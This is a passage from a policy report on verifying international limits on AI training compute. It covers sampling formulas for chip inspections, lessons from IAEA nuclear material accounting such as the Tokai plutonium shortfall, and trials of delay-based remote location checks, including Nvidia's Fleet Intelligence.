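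Chips that pass a check must go straight back into the pool that inspectors sample from. Otherwise the operator would know which ones were safe to remove. Inspection dates should also be hard to predict, or the operator could bring removed chips back in time.

Inspectors may detect a forbidden training run too late to stop it, but a state that wants to finish quickly needs more chips, which makes it easier to catch. Shavit examined the opposite tactic of using fewer chips for longer. If a state halves the number of chips, each round of inspections is about half as likely to catch one, but the run lasts for twice as many rounds, so the two effects nearly cancel. In his calculations, the chance of detection fell by less than 5% even when the run took 100 times as long.

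### Catching a training run

Shavit wanted sampling to catch misuse as well as removal, because a chip that helped with a forbidden training run may never have left its declared rack. In his design, software built into each chip would, at random moments, save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. An inspector would check each sampled chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to produce training records that account for each fingerprint.

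A chip that took part in the run is useful evidence only if it saved a fingerprint while doing so. If chips save f fingerprints a day on average, the chance that a chip saves at least one in d days is 1 − e^(−fd). Shavit multiplies the share of chips involved by this chance, and his formula, in the notation used here, becomes

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (M/N) × (1 − e^(−fd)))] × d/T

Here s is the number of chips to check in each round, d is the number of days between rounds, T is the length of the run in days, and M is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in that time. The last factor, d/T, divides the checks among the rounds that take place during the run. With one fingerprint every ten days and a round every thirty, about 95% of the chips involved would hold evidence, so the sample needs to be only about 5% larger than if all of them did.

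A fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run broke the limit, since the owner might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, and a verifier who wants to catch smaller breaches must set the threshold lower.

He used the formula in 2023 to estimate the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations. At full speed, around 1,300 of those chips could finish the run in thirty days. A 90% chance of catching it within thirty days of its end would take about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

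The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and perhaps a low one if the chips are brought to a central place. CNAS expected a check of a chip's identity and condition to take less than ten minutes, so 1,000 checks would take an inspector about a month. Inspectors who travel would check fewer chips. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors also leaves out the staff needed to check training records.

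### The estimate with today's chips

The world's AI chips have probably caught up in computing power with Shavit's hypothetical stock of 10 million fast chips, which comes to 30 million H100-equivalents. In this unit, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the total for all AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach about 37.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

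The table applies his formula to both totals, with the same 90% chance, monthly rounds and one fingerprint every ten days.

| Size of run to catch | Checks a year, 15 million H100-equivalents | Checks a year, 37.5 million | Inspectors for 37.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1,150,000 | 2,870,000 | 2,870 |
| 10^25 operations | 115,000 | 287,000 | 287 |
| 10^26 operations | 11,500 | 28,700 | 29 |
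| 10^27 operations | 1,150 | 2,870 | 3 |

A handful of people could therefore do the sampling for a rule aimed only at the largest runs, which now probably approach 10^27 operations. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. A tenth of those chips, running for ninety days at 40% of peak speed, would do about 6 × 10^26 operations. Sampling for MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, however, would take about 2,900 inspectors, ten times as many as the IAEA has, so a verifier would want to do most of those checks remotely. A later section covers how these numbers grow as chips become cheaper and more widespread.

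The inputs are rough. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the totals include retired chips but leave out smaller manufacturers. Shavit also assumes that every chip trains at its full rated speed, which no real cluster reaches. At 40% of that speed, a run would need 2.5 times as many chips, so the verifier could make 60% fewer checks.

His formula also treats all chips as equally fast, although their speeds vary widely. Epoch AI's estimates by model add up to about 11 million chips sold from 2022 to 2024, many of them weak. Google's TPU v5e has about a fifth of the computing power of an H100, while the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in late 2026 averaged 2.5 times that of an H100. If every serial number had the same chance of selection, a state could divert fewer, faster chips and get the same computing power with much less risk of detection. The verifier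 should make a chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The formula then works with both N and M measured in H100-equivalents.

### Cost compared with nuclear inspections

Baker's claim that chip inspections would cost less than nuclear ones, or at most ten times as much, rests partly on the same formula. He estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during stocktakes, in addition to checking 25,000 seals. For chips, he assumed a deliberately high stock of 2.5 billion and an M of between 10,000 and 100,000. Inspectors would then need between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection. For the 37.5 million H100-equivalents that may exist now, with an M of 10,000, they would need only about 8,600.

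Baker also compared the output lost to chip inspections with the output lost to nuclear inspections. With an M of 10,000, inspectors must examine about 0.023% of the chips, however many there are. He supposes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, which would take up 0.006% of the stock's working time. Even on his cautious assumption that AI chips produce the world's entire output, the loss would be only about three times the 0.002% he estimates for nuclear inspections.

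These figures support his conclusion for the large projects he had in mind, but they cover only one round of checks a year. Monthly rounds would multiply the work by twelve. If the chips were spread evenly across 1,000 data centres, a round of 2,300 random draws would pick at least one chip at about 900 of them. Monthly rounds would therefore require about 10,800 visits a year, nearly four times the IAEA's 2,900 inspections. Mailing chips to inspectors or checking them remotely would avoid most of those trips.

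The comparison no longer holds under a strict cap. With an M of 80, inspectors would have to examine 2.9% of the chips in every round. For today's stock, that is more than a million checks, over six times the number of items and seals in Baker's nuclear estimate. If each check still stopped 100 chips for a day, the stock would lose 0.8% of its working time.

### Chips that sampling cannot find

A random draw cannot select a chip that is not in the register. Epoch AI has collected allegations, most of them unproven in court, that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. If those chips had been in a register of 15 million, about 114 checks would have given a 90% chance of detecting that some were missing. But nobody had registered them, so no number of checks would have helped. Sampling also cannot detect chips from a secret fab or older chips whose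 owners do not declare them.

Sampling also fails if an operator can pass off one chip as another. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men connected with the server maker Super Micro had set out non-working replicas with copied labels for inspectors to find. If inspectors accept half of all substitutes, the verifier needs twice as many checks for the same chance of detection, and if they accept every substitute, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming a chip's identity by attestation, in which the powered-on chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove what it is. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat such protections. He proposes that inspectors also examine the chip itself, because most of these attacks leave physical damage that is hard to hide.

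Sampling is also weaker when several owners each contribute a few chips. Suppose a forbidden run needs 10,000 chips. If they all come from one company with 100,000, a tenth of its stock is involved, and checking 22 of its chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. If ten such companies each contribute 1,000, the same 22 checks at any one of them have only a 20% chance. Shavit proposes sampling all owners together as if they were one. Checking 22 chips at each of the ten companies raises the chance to about 89%. But those 220 checks would turn up only two or three suspect chips, probably at different companies, and each could look like a clerical error to an inspector who saw only that company's results. Because a government can order its companies to split a run this way, the verifier would have to compare results across the whole country before dismissing any suspect chip.

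## The nuclear record: accounting for what goes missing

Inspectors who find chips missing have to work out whether somebody diverted them, lost them or recorded them wrongly. Nuclear inspectors have been making the same judgement about uranium and plutonium for half a century. Their standard method carries over to chips fairly well, though they have had mixed success.

### How the IAEA balances its books

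Every nuclear plant under IAEA inspection keeps accounts for one or more separate areas. At the start of an accounting period, usually about a year long, the operator measures all the nuclear material in the area. It then records whatever comes in or goes out, and at the end it measures everything again. The gap between the records and the final measurement is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the formula as

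MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the closing stock. ("Safeguards" is the agency's word for its inspections and accounting.) A plant that opens with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and closes with 518 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. A negative result means that the operator found more than the records showed.

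In plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects the measured amount of nuclear material to differ from the recorded amount, because no measurement is exact. It puts the normal error at about 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants, 1% for reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel) and 25% for waste stores.

Material can also go missing between two plants. If the sender says a drum holds 100 kg of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg. The IAEA keeps running totals of both kinds of gap, because a loss too small to notice in one year may be obvious after ten.

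The agency decides whether a gap matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, including an allowance for waste during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics consider these figures too high and think a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much.

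Inspectors also have to find a loss in time to act on it. The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity before the state could turn it into weapon parts. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In practice, according to Baker, inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

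Most gaps are small. The Japanese citizens' group CNIC lists the country's plutonium as of 2004 in *Data*, which shows 1.0 kg unaccounted for at one plant and a shipper-receiver difference of 0.4 kg at a fuel factory. But a 1% measurement error is a serious problem at a very large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about nine tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is 90 kg, or more than eleven significant quantities. The anti-nuclear group WISE argues that the IAEA would struggle to tell a diversion of this size, enough for a weapon every four to six weeks, from routine discrepancies. The numbers support the group's point about accounting, which is why the agency also relies on cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

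### 206 kg of missing plutonium

In January 2003, Japan announced that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities. The government denied that anyone could have removed it illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

The missing 206 kg of plutonium was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what the power stations calculated they had sent and what Tokai measured, and it had built up over 25 years. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a used fuel rod, so the power stations had estimated it with a computer model of their reactors. Tokai measured it only after cutting up the rods and dissolving the fuel. Some of the missing plutonium may never have existed.

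In an April 2003 report, Japan's science ministry accounted for 147 kg of the gap. About 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that held the fuel, which the plant discards before it measures anything. The operator had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to develop an instrument that could detect this plutonium. Another 29 kg had decayed while the fuel was in storage, a loss that nobody had subtracted before 1994. The largest part, 106 kg, had gone into the waste tanks with the liquid used to wash the plant's filters. That liquid bypassed the tank where the plant measured its plutonium.

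The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium the plant had processed. The ministry judged this to be within normal measurement and calculation error, and said the IAEA had confirmed that the corrected figures were reasonable. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the ministry also said there was no fear that plutonium had been removed or lost.

The accounts alone could not justify that much confidence, since 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities and nobody had found it. The case for ruling out diversion also rested on the plant's cameras, seals and inspections, which had given the IAEA no reason to suspect it. Independent measurement helped too. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and told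 the Japanese authorities in 1998 that its results differed from the operator's. The corrected accounts came five years later. The ministry conceded that this was too slow and promised to deal with any similar problem faster.

Tokai's operator had already had trouble with missing plutonium in 1994. Japanese officials admitted, only under pressure from an American group, that the operator had found 154 pounds (70 kg) it had not previously accounted for. The plutonium was still in the building. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that it had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

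### Counting chips one at a time

A data centre can count its chips exactly, and unlike nuclear material, chips don't stick to pipes or decay into something else. The IAEA already treats whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, differently from powders and liquids. For whole items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result, although the cause may be only a bookkeeping mistake.

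Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, and ships or scraps 8,000. It should have 112,000. If inspectors count 111,400, 600 chips are unaccounted for, or about 0.5% of the stock. A gap of that size would be unremarkable at a reprocessing plant, but it needs an explanation at a data centre.

Breaking a training cap of 10^26 operations within a year would take about 7,900 H100s, so 600 chips are too few. But if fifty data centres each had the same gap, 30,000 chips would be missing, nearly four times the number required. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps across the whole country and also check how many are shortages and how many are surpluses. Honest counting errors should produce some of each. If each site's error were typically about 600 chips and equally likely to go either way, the errors would largely cancel, leaving a net national surplus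 or shortage of around 4,200. Such errors would be very unlikely to produce shortages at all fifty sites.

Unlike plutonium accountants, chip inspectors can use serial numbers to identify which items are missing as well as how many. If 600 missing chips had all arrived in one delivery, inspectors would start with the carrier. If the chips had all come from one room, inspectors would question the staff who worked there. Checking serial numbers would also expose a data centre that had replaced 600 missing registered chips with undeclared ones, because the total would be right but the serial numbers would not match.

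Most of the plutonium that the ministry traced at Tokai had left in the filter liquid, a route that nobody was measuring. A data centre might lose track of chips in a similar way if a technician returned faulty ones to the manufacturer under warranty without passing them through the shipping desk. A large gap could be innocent and still take years to explain, so the verifier should check every way out of the building before the first count.

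The packaging plant comes closest to having the problem of bulk measurement, unless inspectors count the rejected chips there too. If a plant receives wafers holding 5 million chips a year and the verifier can only estimate what share of them work, an error of one percentage point would leave 50,000 chips in doubt, which is more than the fifty data centres in the example lost in total.

The timeliness goal also needs adapting. A stolen chip doesn't need conversion, only installation in a working server, so the time available to detect the loss and respond is mostly the length of the forbidden training run. About 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in ninety days. If a state removed them just after a count and had a site ready, quarterly counts might not reveal the loss until the run was ending. Monthly counts would leave about two months to respond.

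### Innocent losses can be as large as a violation

Some chips will go missing even if nobody is cheating. Suppose theft, clerical error and equipment failure leave 0.1% of chips unaccounted for. This figure is illustrative, because there is no chip register from which to measure the real rate. In a stock of 10 million, 10,000 chips would be missing, more than the 7,900 that could break the cap. A verifier that treated every missing chip as evidence of a violation would accuse every state with a large stock. But if it accepted losses of 0.1%, a cheating state could take enough chips for a forbidden run.

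Innocent losses also make sampling inspections harder to interpret. The 2,300 random checks that would give a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000 chips would be just as likely to find a missing chip if all 10,000 losses were innocent. Inspectors would need to know whether more chips were missing than usual. With 10,000 checks, they should find about 10 missing from innocent losses alone, and about 20 if somebody had diverted another 10,000 chips. If they raised the alarm at 15 or more, they would catch the diversion about 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest state about 8% of the time. This method takes more than four times as many checks, and it works only if the verifier knows the normal rate of loss. A state planning to cheat could exaggerate its losses for a few years beforehand to make the normal rate look higher.

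It would be better to leave as few losses unexplained as possible. Equipment failures should be the easiest to explain because the failed chip still exists and can be inspected. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, owners of 10 million chips would report about 45,000 failures annually. If a fifth of those reports were false, 9,000 working chips would drop out of the count each year, so the verifier can't accept a report of failure without seeing the chip.

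The IAEA lists several ways a state might conceal a diversion. These include overstating shipments or discards, hiding the diversion in material unaccounted for (MUF) or in a shipper-receiver difference, using dummy items, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. For chips, serial numbers help against borrowing, provided inspectors confirm that each number belongs to the chip that carries it.

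### When a shipment disappears

If a lorry carrying 100 eight-chip servers leaves an assembly plant and never reaches the data centre that bought them, the verifier has to decide what to do about 800 missing chips. Nuclear practice and the chip-monitoring designs provide most of a procedure for this, and the details below that have no source are inferred from them.

The first step is to set a deadline for reporting a missing shipment. The IAEA matches shipments against receipts and sends states the results twice a year, which would be too slow for chips that could complete a forbidden run in ninety days. A reasonable rule would require both the sender and the buyer to report a missing shipment within two days of when it was due. The two-day limit is an inference, but it should be workable because, under the 14-day notice rule in MIRI's draft treaty, the verifier would already know when to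 expect the shipment.

Somebody must then be responsible for the chips. Shavit would make the last company to hold them answer for the loss. Baker thinks investigators could trace a loss to a particular building or vehicle, its owner and the state that hosts it, if security rules along the whole supply chain made quiet theft difficult. The carrier could remain responsible until the buyer had checked the serial numbers and signed for the chips, so that neither could blame the other for a gap in the records. This rule is also an inference, though it resembles ordinary commercial practice.

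If the carrier says the lorry burned, inspectors should ask to see the remains. The IAEA stops tracking nuclear material only after determining that it has been used up, has been diluted until it is useless for nuclear work, or has become practically impossible to recover. Under MIRI's draft, chips would similarly count as working until officials certified their destruction. A fire would probably leave enough metal and circuit board for inspectors to estimate how many servers had been on the lorry, but heat might destroy the serial numbers. The verifier could then accept as destroyed the number of chips that the debris accounts for, and keep the rest listed as missing. If a ship sank in deep water, inspectors might have to rely on loading records and witnesses, and they could reasonably be less certain about those chips.

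The verifier could also add the loss to running totals for each carrier, owner and state, much as the IAEA adds up gaps over several periods. One missing lorry may be bad luck, but three lost by the same company in a year would need another explanation. The totals would show whether a state's losses were approaching the number needed for a violation, even if each incident had looked minor.

Meanwhile, investigators would look for the chips. When the IAEA finds an anomaly, it usually starts by asking the state to explain. It can then request documents, repeat its measurements (sometimes with a production line shut down), or ask for a special inspection with wider access. Documents can help even when the state is lying. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the IAEA found that the shipping papers gave the purpose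 as acid filtration. For the missing lorry, investigators could compare the invoice, the insurance claim and the driver's route, and search for the serial numbers at other sites. If the evidence pointed to a particular building, the verifier could ask for a challenge inspection.

Some losses will stay unexplained, and the agreement needs a rule for them. Baker sums up the IAEA's principle as "guilty until verified innocent". The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that the state is complying, without having to prove that the state diverted material. A chip agreement could apply a milder presumption and count unexplained chips as available to the state where they were last seen, without claiming that its government took them. If the verifier could tolerate a loss of 1,300 chips in transit, as in the earlier example, the missing lorry would use up more than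 half that allowance. Once the total reached 1,300, the state might face extra inspections or a halt to new deliveries.

This presumption is an inference, and it has drawbacks. It would penalise a state for being robbed, and a rival could arrange thefts to make it look guilty. The chips might also have crossed a border, in which case the wrong state would lose its allowance. Governments that expected a penalty might be slower to admit losses, so the verifier would want to be more lenient with those that reported promptly and cooperated. But if unexplained losses had no consequences, they would give a cheating state cover, and Shavit assumes that a state will break the rules only if it can still appear to be complying.

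Even the IAEA does not apply its principle strictly. Baker finds that the agency does not report every anomaly to the Security Council and seems to report only when there is fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. An automatic rule for chips would be stricter than nuclear practice, and the United States and China might refuse to accept it.

### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

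Baker's review of the nuclear record found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement. Dozens of states have nuclear facilities, and these agreements have been in use since the 1970s. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and barred by it from having them, but none acquired them while still a member. North Korea acquired them after withdrawing from the treaty.

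This is good evidence that counting declared material works, though it is weaker than it sounds. Baker inferred that there had been no large diversion because none of his many sources mentioned one, but a successful diversion might have stayed secret. Iraq also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor after it invaded Kuwait. It cancelled the plan because bombing by the American-led coalition had happened to destroy other equipment it needed, not because of inspections. Reports from Yugoslavia and South Korea describe diversions, but of tiny amounts.

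The IAEA did much worse at finding sites that states had not declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while under standard agreements, and routine inspections did not reveal them. Iraq housed part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The standard agreement had never aimed to find secret sites. According to the explanations Baker collected, its negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would spot and report secret sites, and that most states would find a complete nuclear industry too difficult to build in secret. They also thought that states would not accept wide access for inspectors, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding secret sites anyway. The case for chip monitoring rests on a similar assumption, that a secret fab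 would be difficult to build. That assumption is more plausible for chips at present, because so few companies can make the necessary machines, but the nuclear negotiators also had some reason for their view when they wrote the agreement.

After Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit suspected sites almost anywhere. Each state has to ratify it separately, and many have not. Baker found no major failure under the protocol, but few states have tested it. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both the protocol and the safeguards agreement it supplements. If a chip treaty covered only declared data centres at first, adding a way to detect secret ones could take decades.

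Most of the leads about secret sites came from spies and satellites. The IAEA investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War. These are only four cases, and almost all of them involved states without an Additional Protocol in force, but they suggest that a chip inspectorate would depend heavily on governments willing to share intelligence about each other. Inspectors add credibility, because other states are more likely to believe an international body than a rival's spies.

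Material accounting had one notable success against a hidden programme, in North Korea, where the IAEA's first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. A chip inspectorate could look for similar inconsistencies between a state's first declaration and manufacturers' sales records.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a better guide to how the United States and China would behave. Baker found one accusation of a serious secret violation across the three treaties with extensive inspections. About five years after Russia began developing a banned intermediate-range missile, the United States accused it of doing so. Baker tentatively considers this soon enough, because Russia had not yet gained a large military advantage. For AI, a five-year delay would be far too long, because a training run takes months.

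Baker's review ends in early 2023, and the inspection systems it covers have since weakened. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors then lost access to it, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months. It had not found that Iran had diverted the uranium, but it could no longer say where all of it was. New START was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear forces. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

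The Iranian case shows that years of careful counting can lose their value within months if inspectors are shut out. Any chip register would face the same risk, and chips would be easier to move in the meantime than canisters of enriched uranium.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Nuclear work leaves traces. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors wiped surfaces and found particles of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. If a state removed its chips before a challenge inspection, inspectors might find high-capacity power lines and cooling equipment, but these would not prove that the building had held AI chips. The right to inspect a suspected site is therefore less useful for chips than for nuclear material, unless inspectors can arrive quickly.

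A state also has to take conspicuous steps to turn civilian nuclear material into a weapon. It must enrich uranium further or separate plutonium, and then make the metal parts. But an operator can break a training cap using chips in a declared data centre without moving or modifying them. Nuclear accountants never had to check what a computer was calculating, so their record offers little help with that problem.

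The amount that matters is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but the number of chips needed for a violation falls as chips and training methods improve. A loss that was acceptable when the treaty began might later be enough for a breach, so old losses would need reassessing each time the threshold changed. Chips eventually wear out, but at the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a hidden stock of 10,000 would lose only about 45 a year.

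Advanced chips should be easier to control than nuclear material in one respect, because their supply chain runs through a handful of companies, whereas uranium deposits, processing equipment and nuclear plants are spread across many countries. Several states built secret nuclear sites to avoid inspectors, but a state would have much more trouble making chips in secret. It would probably have to divert them from somebody else's production or use ones sold before the register began. Diversion from declared sites might therefore be a more attractive way to cheat than it was for nuclear material, so the absence of known nuclear diversions could be falsely reassuring about chips.

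The two systems would also inspect different states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five states it recognises as nuclear powers accept them voluntarily at some civilian plants. A chip agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, both among those five. The closest precedents for inspecting such powerful countries are the American treaties with Moscow, whose inspectors counted missiles and bombers. Chips are easier to hide than those weapons and are sold by the million.

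## Trials of remote location checks

A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help prove where it is without a visit from an inspector. A verifier would find it very hard to work without such remote checks under a cap as strict as MIRI's, where each round of sampling would take about 288,000 checks. Researchers have mostly developed remote checks for US export controls, where officials want to know which country a chip is in. A treaty verifier would often need to know which building it is in, which is much harder to determine.

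### Timing a chip's answer

The leading method is the delay-based location check. The verifier sets up a server, known as a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip uses attestation to sign the number with its secret key and sends the result back. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, an operator can't record one answer and replay it later.

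Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

d = ½ × t × v

The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling both ways, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. The round-trip time t includes the time the chip spends signing, and each millisecond of signing that the verifier can't safely subtract adds 100 km to the limit.

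Suppose an owner says a chip is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed answer from the chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 km of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, and an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China. An answer in 30 milliseconds wouldn't rule out China, because the chip could be in Johor on a slow connection or somewhere in southern China.

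Using more landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. If two landmarks 500 km apart each get an answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of both, so it must be in an overlap about 100 km wide and 330 km long. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation that argues for the US bill discussed below, describes a common version in which a chip contacts a dozen or more landmarks.

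A dishonest operator can delay a chip's answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't send the answer before the challenge arrives. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented chips, therefore concludes that a short delay shows a chip is near the landmark, but a long delay is no evidence that it is outside a forbidden region.

The rule that a chip can't seem nearer than it is holds only under certain conditions. One is that the verifier converts delays into distances using the physical speed limit, not typical internet speeds. The physical limit usually overstates the distance, because real cables bend and network equipment adds delay. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a private fibre link avoids much of the usual congestion and routing. A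 chip on such a link can reply faster than typical speeds would allow, and so seem nearer than it is. Even the limit for fibre isn't absolute, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier checking a government should probably use that figure, which turns the 1,000 km in the example into 1,500 km.

The key also has to stay secret. Anyone with a copy could put a small computer beside the landmark and have it answer in place of a chip on the other side of the world. Avellar and Grunewald write that the landmarks must also be secure, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements directly.

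Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres by IAPS's figures, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But cheap equipment can fake a satellite signal, and the real signal is too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS therefore prefers delay-based methods, at least where the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

### What the trials found

The published trials are few and small. IAPS used real internet timing data to illustrate how officials could test an owner's claim about a chip's location, using Japan and China as the example. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s that used servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives the number of servers or the error in kilometres,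 so the demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange but not how accurately the method could locate it.

The rented-chip trial of 2026 produced better results. It used as landmarks 167 machines in the public measurement network of RIPE, Europe's internet-address registry. The trial placed an Nvidia V100, a model from 2017, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all eleven decoys. It placed a B200, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, within 44 km. According to the paper, the B200 result was more precise because the landmarks around that chip were closer together.

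Eleven decoys are too few to establish reliability. A check that missed one decoy in five would still have about a 9% chance of rejecting all eleven. The trial also used a fingerprint of the hardware to identify each chip, instead of attestation, because customers who rent chips often can't access the built-in key. That makes the result more relevant to old chips, some of which have no suitable key, but the paper concedes that a fingerprint gives weaker guarantees than a key inside the chip.

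An error of 270 km is often good enough for export controls but not for a treaty, because the chip could be anywhere in an area almost as large as the United Kingdom. Even an error of 44 km leaves about 6,000 square kilometres, enough to contain a declared data centre and several secret ones. If a state moved a chip to a secret site 30 km away, this would add about 0.3 milliseconds to the signal's round trip, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary network variation.

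A landmark inside the data centre would help only a limited amount, because showing that a chip was within 1 km would require the whole exchange, including the signing, to take no more than a hundredth of a millisecond. IAPS suggests recording each chip's normal delays and investigating even small changes. A sudden change could mean that somebody had moved the chip, though new cables or routing could also cause one.

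### What remote checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop, and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The range comes from IAPS's estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. IAPS had also suggested that a simple version aimed only at smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The demonstration with Google's servers somewhat supports the lower figure, since it suggests a verifier could rent much of what it needs.

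At the top of the range, checking 10 million chips remotely every week would cost about 2.4 cents a check. CNAS's scheme for mailing chips to trade offices would cost about $2,400 a check for 5,000 checks a year, but it would also let an official examine each chip for tampering.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared methods of checking chips' locations and investigated what these checks can and can't do for export controls (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). According to CSET's summary, the two best methods were delay-based checks and physical inspections, and delay-based checks were more cost-effective. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine delay-based checks with a small number of inspections.

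That ranking may not apply under a treaty, because confirming that a chip is still in a particular building would take more inspections, which would shrink the cost advantage.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has the largest working system. TRT World reported in late 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated optional software that estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia built the software, later named Fleet Intelligence, partly to let data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

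Operators install a program on their servers that collects data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program cannot change anything on the servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), anyone can read the program's code, and Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026. The service supports chips from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) onwards, but uses attestation only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Since the H100 demonstration relied on a key already in the chip, the lack of attestation for Hopper may be due more to software than to hardware.

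The system was voluntary at first. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* added that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

On 30 November, as Congress examined Nvidia's compliance with export controls, the company extended the duty to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have, and where, when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported.

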